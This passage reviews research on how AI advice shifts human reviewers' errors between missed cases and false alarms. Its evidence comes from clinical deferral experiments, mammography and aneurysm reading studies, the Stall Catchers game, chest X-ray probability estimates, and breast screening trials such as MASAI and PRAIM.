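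Each clinician did three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 of the 135 scores, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. They could still see the remaining scores for the same patient, which were mostly right. The results below are for the 28 conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

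| | Correct decisions | Absent conditions treated (wrongful rejections) | Present conditions left untreated (wrongful approvals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing a wrong prediction made both errors more common. Withholding the prediction removed nearly all of the extra wrongful rejections but none of the extra wrongful approvals. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference and see only that about half of the extra errors had disappeared. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients.

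The message may not have been neutral because the clinicians took it as a hint that the condition was absent. Before their first case with the AI, they had to tick a box confirming that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. They might also have given too much weight to the scores they could see. For example, if the AI gives a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a clinician might attribute the patient's shortness of breath to heart failure and forget that the patient could have both. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation had found that deferral reduced the harm from AI errors, but its participants saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing.

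Clinicians may also have taken the message as a sign that a case was difficult. They rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked alone (1.17).

It isn't clear whether the clinicians raised their thresholds or became worse at telling who needed treatment. The rates in the table imply a discrimination score (d′) of 0.75 for clinicians working alone, 0.10 with the wrong predictions shown and 0.43 with them withheld. The criterion (c) moved much less, from −0.12 to −0.18 and 0.01 respectively. Withholding the predictions therefore seems to have restored about half of the lost discrimination and made clinicians slightly less inclined to treat. For the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the change seems to have been almost entirely in threshold, as d′ held steady and c rose by about 0.25. For the 191 physicians, d′ fell by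 half.

These calculations are rough. Each column of the table comes from a separate statistical model, and the columns don't quite agree. The bottom row gives an overall accuracy of 55%, but a simple average would have to fall between the accuracy on present conditions (58%) and on absent ones (59%). The margins of error are also wide, particularly for wrongful rejections. The rise in wrongful approvals from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison with them.

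Clinicians who had never used such tools at work left 43% of the conditions that were present untreated when the AI deferred, up from 30% when they worked alone. Among clinicians who had used them, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%. Perhaps people learn what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

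### Missed cancers and false flags

In the deferral experiment, participants knew when the AI had withheld a judgment. When a tool marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, the absence of a mark is more ambiguous, because the scan might be healthy or might contain a cancer that the tool missed. The Nottingham eye-tracking study described earlier, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), examined this situation. Its ten readers worked in England's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The tool, a commercial product from Lunit, marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

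The researchers chose the 60 cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It had flagged 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14, and it had wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women. Median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found about ten of the 14 without the tool and five or six with it. The tool's failure to flag these cancers therefore led to many more wrongful approvals. Its false flags didn't add any wrongful rejections, since the typical reader wrongly recalled about 11 of those 14 healthy women without the tool and eight or nine with it.

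Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should worry more about missed cancers than about false flags, since readers can dismiss a false flag. But the usual way to make a tool miss fewer cancers is to have it flag more. The researchers don't want more flags either, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, AuntMinnie reports. More false flags might also teach readers to ignore the marks, as the gauge prone to false alarms did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

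The sample is so small that one reader changing their mind about one missed cancer shifts the result by seven percentage points. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the effect of a second reading alone is unknown. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists the limits that the researchers acknowledge: few healthy cases without flags, a single vendor's software, and readers with little experience of using AI.

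The mix of cases matters even more. This tool missed 35% of the cancers in the test only because the researchers chose the cases so that it would. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer, a tool might flag 63 of the 70. If readers' sensitivity on the other seven fell by 32 points, they would miss about two more cancers. A gain of less than four points on the 63 flagged cancers would make up for that. The experiment shows how much readers' sensitivity can fall when the tool fails to flag a cancer, but not whether screening with the tool finds more or fewer cancers overall.

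The eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, described earlier, used a more ordinary mix of right and wrong AI output. Radiologists' detection accuracy improved, but RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity or specificity. The balance between the two kinds of error therefore didn't detectably shift in this study, where the tool was mostly right. Accuracy can improve without such a shift if readers' suspicion ratings separate cancers from healthy scans more clearly but few ratings cross the threshold for recall.

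False flags can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The Nottingham readers were also very experienced, so their resistance to false flags may not extend to less experienced readers.

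Experience doesn't fully protect people, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures combine ratings that were too high with ratings that were too low, so they show how strongly people followed the tool but not how the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections changed.

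### Whether the direction of the tool's errors matters

The Nottingham result suggests that a tool's misses mislead people more easily than its false alarms do, but experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain don't support this as a general rule. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked members of the public to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, a majority of light cells did. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples, and participants then judged another 25 without it.

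The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up ten of the 60. In the second and third experiments, these samples had 60% dark cells and 40% light cells. Half the participants had the opposite rule from the other half, so the same wrong advice was a false alarm for some and a miss for others.

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people made clearly more errors when the AI raised false alarms than when it missed the disease. The researchers hadn't expected this, so they ran two more experiments, and neither found a significant difference. In the second, which had 198 participants, people who hadn't been warned that AI can make mistakes got 35% of the trap samples wrong when the AI raised false alarms and 24% when it missed the disease. Among those who had been warned, the figures were 15% and 19%. In the third, which had 243 participants, people made more errors when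 the AI raised false alarms, and the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06). If there is a real difference, it is the opposite of what the Nottingham study found.

A difference might not appear in this task for several reasons. The participants weren't doctors, and nothing in the experiment made a missed disease worse than a false alarm. The task was also very easy. In the third experiment, people without AI got only 4% of the trap samples wrong. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may not have cared which way they erred.

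Despite the lack of a difference, the balance of errors could still shift. People followed wrong advice of both kinds, so their errors leaned toward whichever kind the tool made more often. In the third experiment, people with the AI got about a third of the trap samples wrong, and every one of those errors was the type the AI made. A tool that only raises false alarms will therefore add wrongful rejections, and one that only misses cases will add wrongful approvals.

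Some of the slant remained after the AI was switched off. Participants who had received no warning still got 24% of the trap samples wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. When a sample had equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants who had used the AI also tended to classify it in the direction of the AI's errors. If an organisation withdrew a faulty tool, its reviewers' error balance might therefore not return to normal straight away.

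If people pick up a tool's slant, designers can choose that slant deliberately. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this with 58 users of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. A missed stall is a wrongful approval, and calling a flowing vessel stalled is a wrongful rejection.

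Participants judged 40 videos alone and later judged 40 with advice from a simulated AI, with practice rounds before each set. Half of the videos showed stalls. All three versions of the AI were right 75% of the time, but one missed stalls and raised false alarms equally often, one rarely raised false alarms, and one rarely missed a stall.

| Version of the AI | AI's sensitivity / specificity | Users' sensitivity, alone → with AI | Users' specificity, alone → with AI | Missed stalls per false alarm, alone → with AI |
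|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% / 75% | 57% → 66% | 75% → 79% | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| Few false alarms | 55% / 95% | 56% → 60% | 75% → 84% | 1.8 → 2.5 |
| Few misses | 95% / 55% | 59% → 72% | 77% → 81% | 1.8 → 1.5 |

All three versions helped users with both kinds of case, but they helped most where the AI itself was strong. The error balance therefore moved towards missed stalls with the second version, which gave few false alarms, and away from them with the third, which missed few stalls. Users' thresholds shifted only modestly compared with the difference between the tools. The AI's own threshold (c) was +0.76 in the second version and −0.76 in the third, a gap of about 1.5. Users of those two versions started with almost identical thresholds and ended up only about 0.2 apart.

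Few users noticed which mistake their version of the AI made more often. When asked afterwards, only 4 of 17 people with the few-false-alarms version correctly said that it missed stalls more often, and only 5 of 16 with the few-misses version correctly said that it raised false alarms more often. Most people in both groups thought it made the two errors equally often, even though they had practised on 40 videos and seen the right answer after each decision. If people don't notice an imbalance this large after direct feedback, reviewers who rarely learn the outcome of their decisions have little chance of noticing a smaller one.

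Wrong advice was also easier to reject when it was a false alarm. Users followed about half of the wrong recommendations from the version with few false alarms, whose mistakes were nearly all missed stalls, but only about a third of those from the version with few misses. This agrees with the Nottingham result. One user's comment suggests a reason. When the AI flagged a stall, this person would replay the video "to figure out what it saw". An alarm gives people something specific to check, whereas without one they would have to search the whole video again to find a stall the AI had missed.

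Another explanation from Inkpen and colleagues is that users were already good at recognising flowing vessels and so could tell when the AI was wrong about one. They recommend tuning a tool to make up for its users' weaknesses. Among the 33 users of middling ability, those who used the version with few misses gained most, going from 70% accuracy to 80%, but there were only eight of them. Across all users, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three versions.

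### Uncertain predictions and double counting

Most of the tools so far gave a verdict or marked a suspicious area, but a tool can instead give a probability and leave people to draw their own conclusions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a tool of this kind, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

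The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions. Yet on average they did no better with the AI than without it. They made better decisions when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse ones when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history improved their estimates, so they could use extra information.

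Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and they treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI's evidence would, on its own, only have reduced how much they gained from it, but treating it as independent can make people do worse than they would with no AI.

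Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The radiologist notices the shadow and estimates 30%, and the AI, using the same shadow, also estimates 30%. The AI's estimate adds no new evidence, so the radiologist's should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence counts the shadow twice and arrives at 62%. Giving the AI's estimate a quarter of the weight that separate evidence would deserve reduces this to about 38%.

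Even that smaller change can alter the decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' choices that the radiologists considered a wrongful rejection half as bad as a wrongful approval. By the cost rule, the radiologists should recommend follow-up when the probability exceeds 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. The probability for the patient with the faint shadow was just below this threshold and is now above it.

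The results fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them. Radiologists who would have been confident without the AI that an abnormality was absent also did worse with it, and an estimate near zero can hardly move except upwards. Both findings suggest more wrongful rejections. But the main analysis counts both kinds of wrong decision together, so the size of any shift in the balance between them is uncertain.

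Because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be better for either the AI or the radiologist to decide alone than for the radiologist to decide with the AI's help. The AI would handle the cases it was confident about, and radiologists would see the rest without its predictions. That calculation uses the decisions radiologists made without AI predictions. In the deferral experiment, however, clinicians who knew that the AI had declined to answer left more conditions untreated than they did when working alone. A system that handed its uncertain cases to radiologists might therefore produce more wrongful approvals than the calculation suggests, especially if radiologists could see its answers for the patient's other conditions.

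This experiment also shows that the "right answer" can itself be uncertain. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so an abnormality counted as present if the average probability given by five specialists was above 50%. The experiment on respiratory failure relied on a similar panel of physicians. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with a cut-off of 30% and reached the same broad conclusions. But the cut-off affects which error is possible in a doubtful case. If the specialists put the probability of a condition at 40%, recommending follow-up is a wrongful rejection with the 50% cut-off but correct with the 30% cut-off.

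### Base rates and stakes outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments used a far higher share of bad cases than a real reviewer would see, because researchers would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few misses. The share of bad cases affects which tool looks best. The table below applies the rates that Stall Catchers users achieved with two of the AI versions to 1,000 videos with different shares of stalls.

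| Share of stalls | AI with few false alarms: missed stalls + false alarms | AI with few misses: missed stalls + false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the experiment) | 200 + 80 = 280 | 140 + 95 = 235 |
| 20% (the ordinary game) | 80 + 128 = 208 | 56 + 152 = 208 |
| 5% | 20 + 152 = 172 | 14 + 181 = 195 |

In the experiment, users made fewer errors with the AI that rarely missed stalls. In the ordinary game, where flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones, they would make equally many errors with either AI, and if only 5% of vessels were stalled, they would make fewer with the other one. The users of the AI that rarely missed stalls were also slightly better to begin with, which makes its results look better at all three stall rates. A lab that cared mainly about missed stalls might still prefer that AI, but at the 5% rate it would get about five extra false alarms for each additional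 stall found, whereas in the experiment users found four additional stalls for each extra false alarm.

Even this assumes that people's sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, and they probably wouldn't. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* shows that radiologists can also behave very differently in a test than in practice. In a set of cases with many added cancers, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. But even without the AI, their sensitivity was markedly higher and their specificity markedly lower than those of the decisions made when the same women were originally screened. They were recalling women much more readily than screening staff do.

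A tool that reassures readers can prevent many needless recalls in a test like that, but fewer in a real clinic. The same caution applies to the Nottingham study, where readers working alone recalled nearly four in five of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Whether advice raises or lowers people's threshold may also depend on where they start. Benk and Miller's participants began with a high threshold and lowered it when they got advice, while the mammogram readers began with a low one and became more willing to clear patients.

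The effect of stakes is harder to judge. Some radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment could earn a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and it made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients, so the lack of real consequences doesn't seem to have made them careless. But the bonus treated errors in both directions alike, and real consequences often don't. Participants faced no risk of being sued over a missed cancer or questioned by a manager for overruling the software. If blame shifts people's thresholds in the way McLaughlin and Spiess describe, these experiments would not detect it.

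A session of 20 minutes, or even two sessions six weeks apart, also can't show what happens after a year of daily use. People might learn when to distrust a tool, as the clinicians with experience of such systems perhaps had. They might also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

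Experiments that plant many AI errors may understate the harm each error does, because participants who often see the tool fail have more reason to be on their guard. In live trials, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, decisions affect real patients and cancers occur at their natural frequency, but researchers learn of a missed cancer only if it is discovered later.

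## Breast screening trials and programmes

Screening programmes discover wrongful recalls much sooner than missed cancers. When radiologists recall a healthy woman, further tests usually clear her within weeks. In Germany this typically takes no more than two weeks, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If radiologists miss a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, a year or more later.

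Programmes therefore estimate wrongful approvals by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The count includes some cancers that grew after the screening and others that were present but invisible on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%), so the original readers may have missed the other 37. The count leaves out slow-growing cancers that readers miss but that cause no symptoms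 before the next round, when the programme finds them and counts them as successes.

Measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow women after screening. American studies usually follow them for one year and report that radiologists catch 80% to 90% of cancers. With two years of follow-up, the figure for Swedish double reading is 74%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on past British mammograms, followed women for 39 months and put the first reader's sensitivity at 44%. Two of the six studies compared in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* had no follow-up and counted only the cancers that screening had found, so by that standard the original readers can't have missed any.

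### Computer-aided detection in the United States

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, the older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. The public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

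*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues of 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, meaning that radiologists recalled 12.8% of healthy women, up from 9.8%. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could easily have been due to chance.

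By the formulas given earlier, d′ hardly changed (2.15 before, 2.13 after), while c fell from 0.22 to 0.07. On these figures, the software made radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at recognising cancer. A statistical model covering all 43 facilities estimated lower overall accuracy with the software than without it.

The extra wrongful rejections were easy to establish because the seven facilities had used the software to read 31,030 mammograms of women without cancer. They had used it to read only 156 mammograms of women with cancer, far too few to tell whether it helped find the disease. That would have taken about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

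Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software to 129,807 that they read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. Specificity was about the same (91.6% with the software, 91.4% without), and so was the number of cancers found, at 4.1 per 1,000. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

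In the study, 107 radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, often because they practised at more than one site. They caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it, a statistically significant drop, while their specificity was about a percentage point higher with it. With the software, c rose from 0 to 0.18 and d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.3, so the shift was towards wrongful approval, the opposite of what Fenton and colleagues found. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

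Perhaps radiologists changed how they used the marks. Even by the most optimistic estimate, the software placed 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer it helped find, so anyone who kept acting on them would have recalled far too many women. Radiologists who learned to dismiss the marks could still have been reassured when the software marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report some kinds of visible lesions when the software had not marked them. The two studies also covered different equipment and different versions of the software, so a change in how radiologists used the marks may not be the explanation.

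Researchers needed nine years after the software's approval to show that it was adding wrongful rejections in ordinary practice, and 17 years to get a reasonable answer about its effect on missed cancers. By 2012, radiologists in the registries that supplied the data were using it for 83% of screening mammograms.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the only randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening to have reported interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 Swedish women at random to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, and the analysis left out 19 of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the main results. (Gommers also led the second eye-tracking study described earlier.)

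In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that about one examination in nine had a second reader.

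Removing the second reader should make wrongful approvals more likely, because one fewer person can flag a suspicious mammogram. The AI's marks and high scores should make wrongful rejections more likely.

| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
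| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 15 in every 1,000 women in each group had a needless recall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false positive rate was also 1.5% in both groups, although recalls were slightly higher with AI (2.2% against 2.0%). If every interval cancer counts as a wrongful approval, there was one wrongful approval for every 8.5 wrongful rejections without AI and one for every 9.6 with it. By the usual formulas, d′ rose from 2.8 to 3.0 and c fell from 0.77 to 0.65. The system as a whole mainly became better at telling cancers from healthy scans, and it also moved slightly towards recall.

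MASAI tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance at 20%. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show superiority, which would have required the whole confidence interval to indicate fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

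News coverage tended to omit this distinction. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". The researchers acknowledged that the trial "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). The trial does support the claim that a programme can drop nearly half of its readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

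The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the fall in interval cancers was not. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the interval cancer rate in the AI group had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening.

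Those extra cancers are hard to classify. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors found about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. If the difference consists of dangerous cancers that were already there, the control group's readers missed nearly 3 per 1,000, of which only 1.76 were counted as interval cancers. The difference may instead consist of cancers that would never have caused trouble, in which case finding them was no benefit, and some of it may be chance.

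The types of interval cancer are slightly more encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 versus 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further locally (38 versus 48). But the trial wasn't designed to test these differences, and it covered a single round of screening at four Swedish sites, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine.

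### PRAIM and the newer trials

The German study PRAIM was over four times as large, but it wasn't randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara. The program tagged more than half of examinations as normal. For about 1.5% that looked highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination clear. This "safety net" can turn an approval into a recall but never the reverse.

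After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Subtracting cancers from recalls leaves about 31 needless recalls per 1,000 with AI and 33 without, so the programme seems to have found more cancers without increasing wrongful rejections.

The safety-net alerts account for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, about half. Several radiologists then met to consider these cases and recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. The precision of these recalls was 38%, against 18% for all recalls in the AI group. Most alerts didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis, but the two rounds of human checking kept most of the false ones from becoming recalls.

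The adjustment matters a great deal, however, because the AI group looks worse in the raw figures. Radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it, and needless recalls were about 38 and 32 per 1,000. The groups differed in both their radiologists and their examinations. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their ordinary software, which had better tools, for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for both differences, and the result held when they varied the method. They also checked that their model gave an estimate of almost no effect where none existed.

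Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) remain unconvinced in their review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They point out that radiologists who opt for AI may differ from those who don't, and that "a tight interval around a confounded estimate is still a confounded estimate". PRAIM's 2025 report also came too early to include interval cancers, so it could count wrongful rejections and the cancers that AI helped to find, but not the cancers that everyone missed.

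A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and published in March 2026 gave the AI more authority. The researchers tested ordinary double reading and an AI procedure on the same 31,301 women. In the AI procedure, the AI cleared low-risk examinations with no human involved, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this procedure found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, which implies that needless recalls also rose by about 15%. The recall rate failed the trial's non-inferiority test.

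Triage alone should have reduced recalls, so the radiologists must have judged the remaining cases differently. The AI's marks may have prompted more recalls, or the radiologists may have grown more suspicious because they knew that triage had removed the easy cases. Detection and recall rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but were stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image.

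| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | Chose between one reader and two, and marked suspicious areas | +29% | +8%, not significant |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Tagged normal examinations and queried some clearances | +18% | −2.5%, not significant |
| Elías-Cabot's trial (Spain) | Cleared low-risk examinations and supported two readers on the rest | +15% | +15% |
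| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | Replaced one of two readers | +4% | −4% |
| AI-STREAM (South Korea) | Supported a single reader | +14% | No significant change |

Every study in the table found at least as many cancers with AI as without it, but recalls rose in some and fell in others. Ciurescu and colleagues also found mixed results in before-and-after comparisons, with recalls falling by about 20% in a Danish programme and rising by 13% in an earlier Spanish one.

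A much larger trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting in England, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. Even a trial of that size might not settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. If the true rates were the ones MASAI observed, each group would need about 590,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. England's three-year gap between screenings should help, because more interval cancers will appear in that time, but it will also delay the results.

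### One program at two thresholds

Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on where a programme sets the threshold and how it settles disagreements between readers and the AI, rather than on the algorithm. A study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) isolates the effect of the threshold. The researchers ran a version of Transpara, the program used in MASAI, on 26,693 digital mammograms from 2010 to 2019 and compared its ratings with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. The program sorted examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, so the researchers had to choose which ratings to count as recalls.

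ITN's *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives the sensitivity and recall rates below. The last two columns assume 6 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly what the published figures imply.

| | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Missed cancers per 1,000 | Healthy women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% | 0.7 | 67 |
| AI, recalling elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 | 136 |
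| AI, recalling elevated or intermediate risk | 94.0% | 41.8% | 0.4 | 412 |

The AI misses twice as many cancers as radiologists do in the middle row and about half as many in the bottom row because its threshold differs (c is +0.22 and −0.67). Its d′ is almost the same in both rows (1.75 and 1.77). The radiologists' d′ was 2.7, so on this data, no threshold would have made this version of the program as good as they were.

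For every 1,000 women, the looser definition of a recall would find about 1.2 more cancers than the stricter one and recall 276 more healthy women, or roughly 235 for each extra cancer found. The change is worth making only if a programme considers a missed cancer more than 235 times as bad as a needless recall. No radiologist in the study saw the AI's ratings, so the study can't show how people would respond to an "intermediate" label. The researchers warn that automation bias "could contribute to many potentially unnecessary recalls" in the intermediate group (quoted in Hall, 2025, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*).

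The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI. When the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody followed up. If she had cancer but doctors diagnosed it more than a year later, the study counted the flag as a false alarm.

The researchers emphasise a different measure, the share of women with a clear result who had no cancer. It was nearly the same for radiologists (99.9%) and the AI at the stricter setting (99.8%), although the AI missed 26% of cancers and the radiologists missed 11%. When only 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a system that cleared everyone would score 99.4% on this measure.

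Programmes can also end up with a new threshold without choosing one. In a British regional programme described by Ciurescu and colleagues, the manufacturer's recommended setting would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment brought this down to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system also needed its threshold reset when it ran in the background at 12 British sites, because the incoming images differed from those in the earlier tests. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 of Transpara to 93.5% with version 2.1. A programme that copied MASAI's rule with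 the newer version would send a different set of women to a second reader.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. It is arguably the most serious harm that screening does to women who would have stayed well, but it counts as a success in the usual measures. The woman had cancer and the radiologist recalled her, so her case raises both sensitivity and precision. It doesn't lower specificity, which is calculated only from women without a cancer diagnosis.

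Nobody can tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so researchers look for indirect signs. One is a rise in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct. Only some of these cases become invasive cancer. In PRAIM, the detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI, while that of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore in situ, the type for which overdiagnosis is the greatest concern. Lehman and colleagues found a similar pattern with the older American software. Detection of in situ cancers was 1.2 per 1,000 with it and 0.9 without it, but detection of invasive cancers did not increase.

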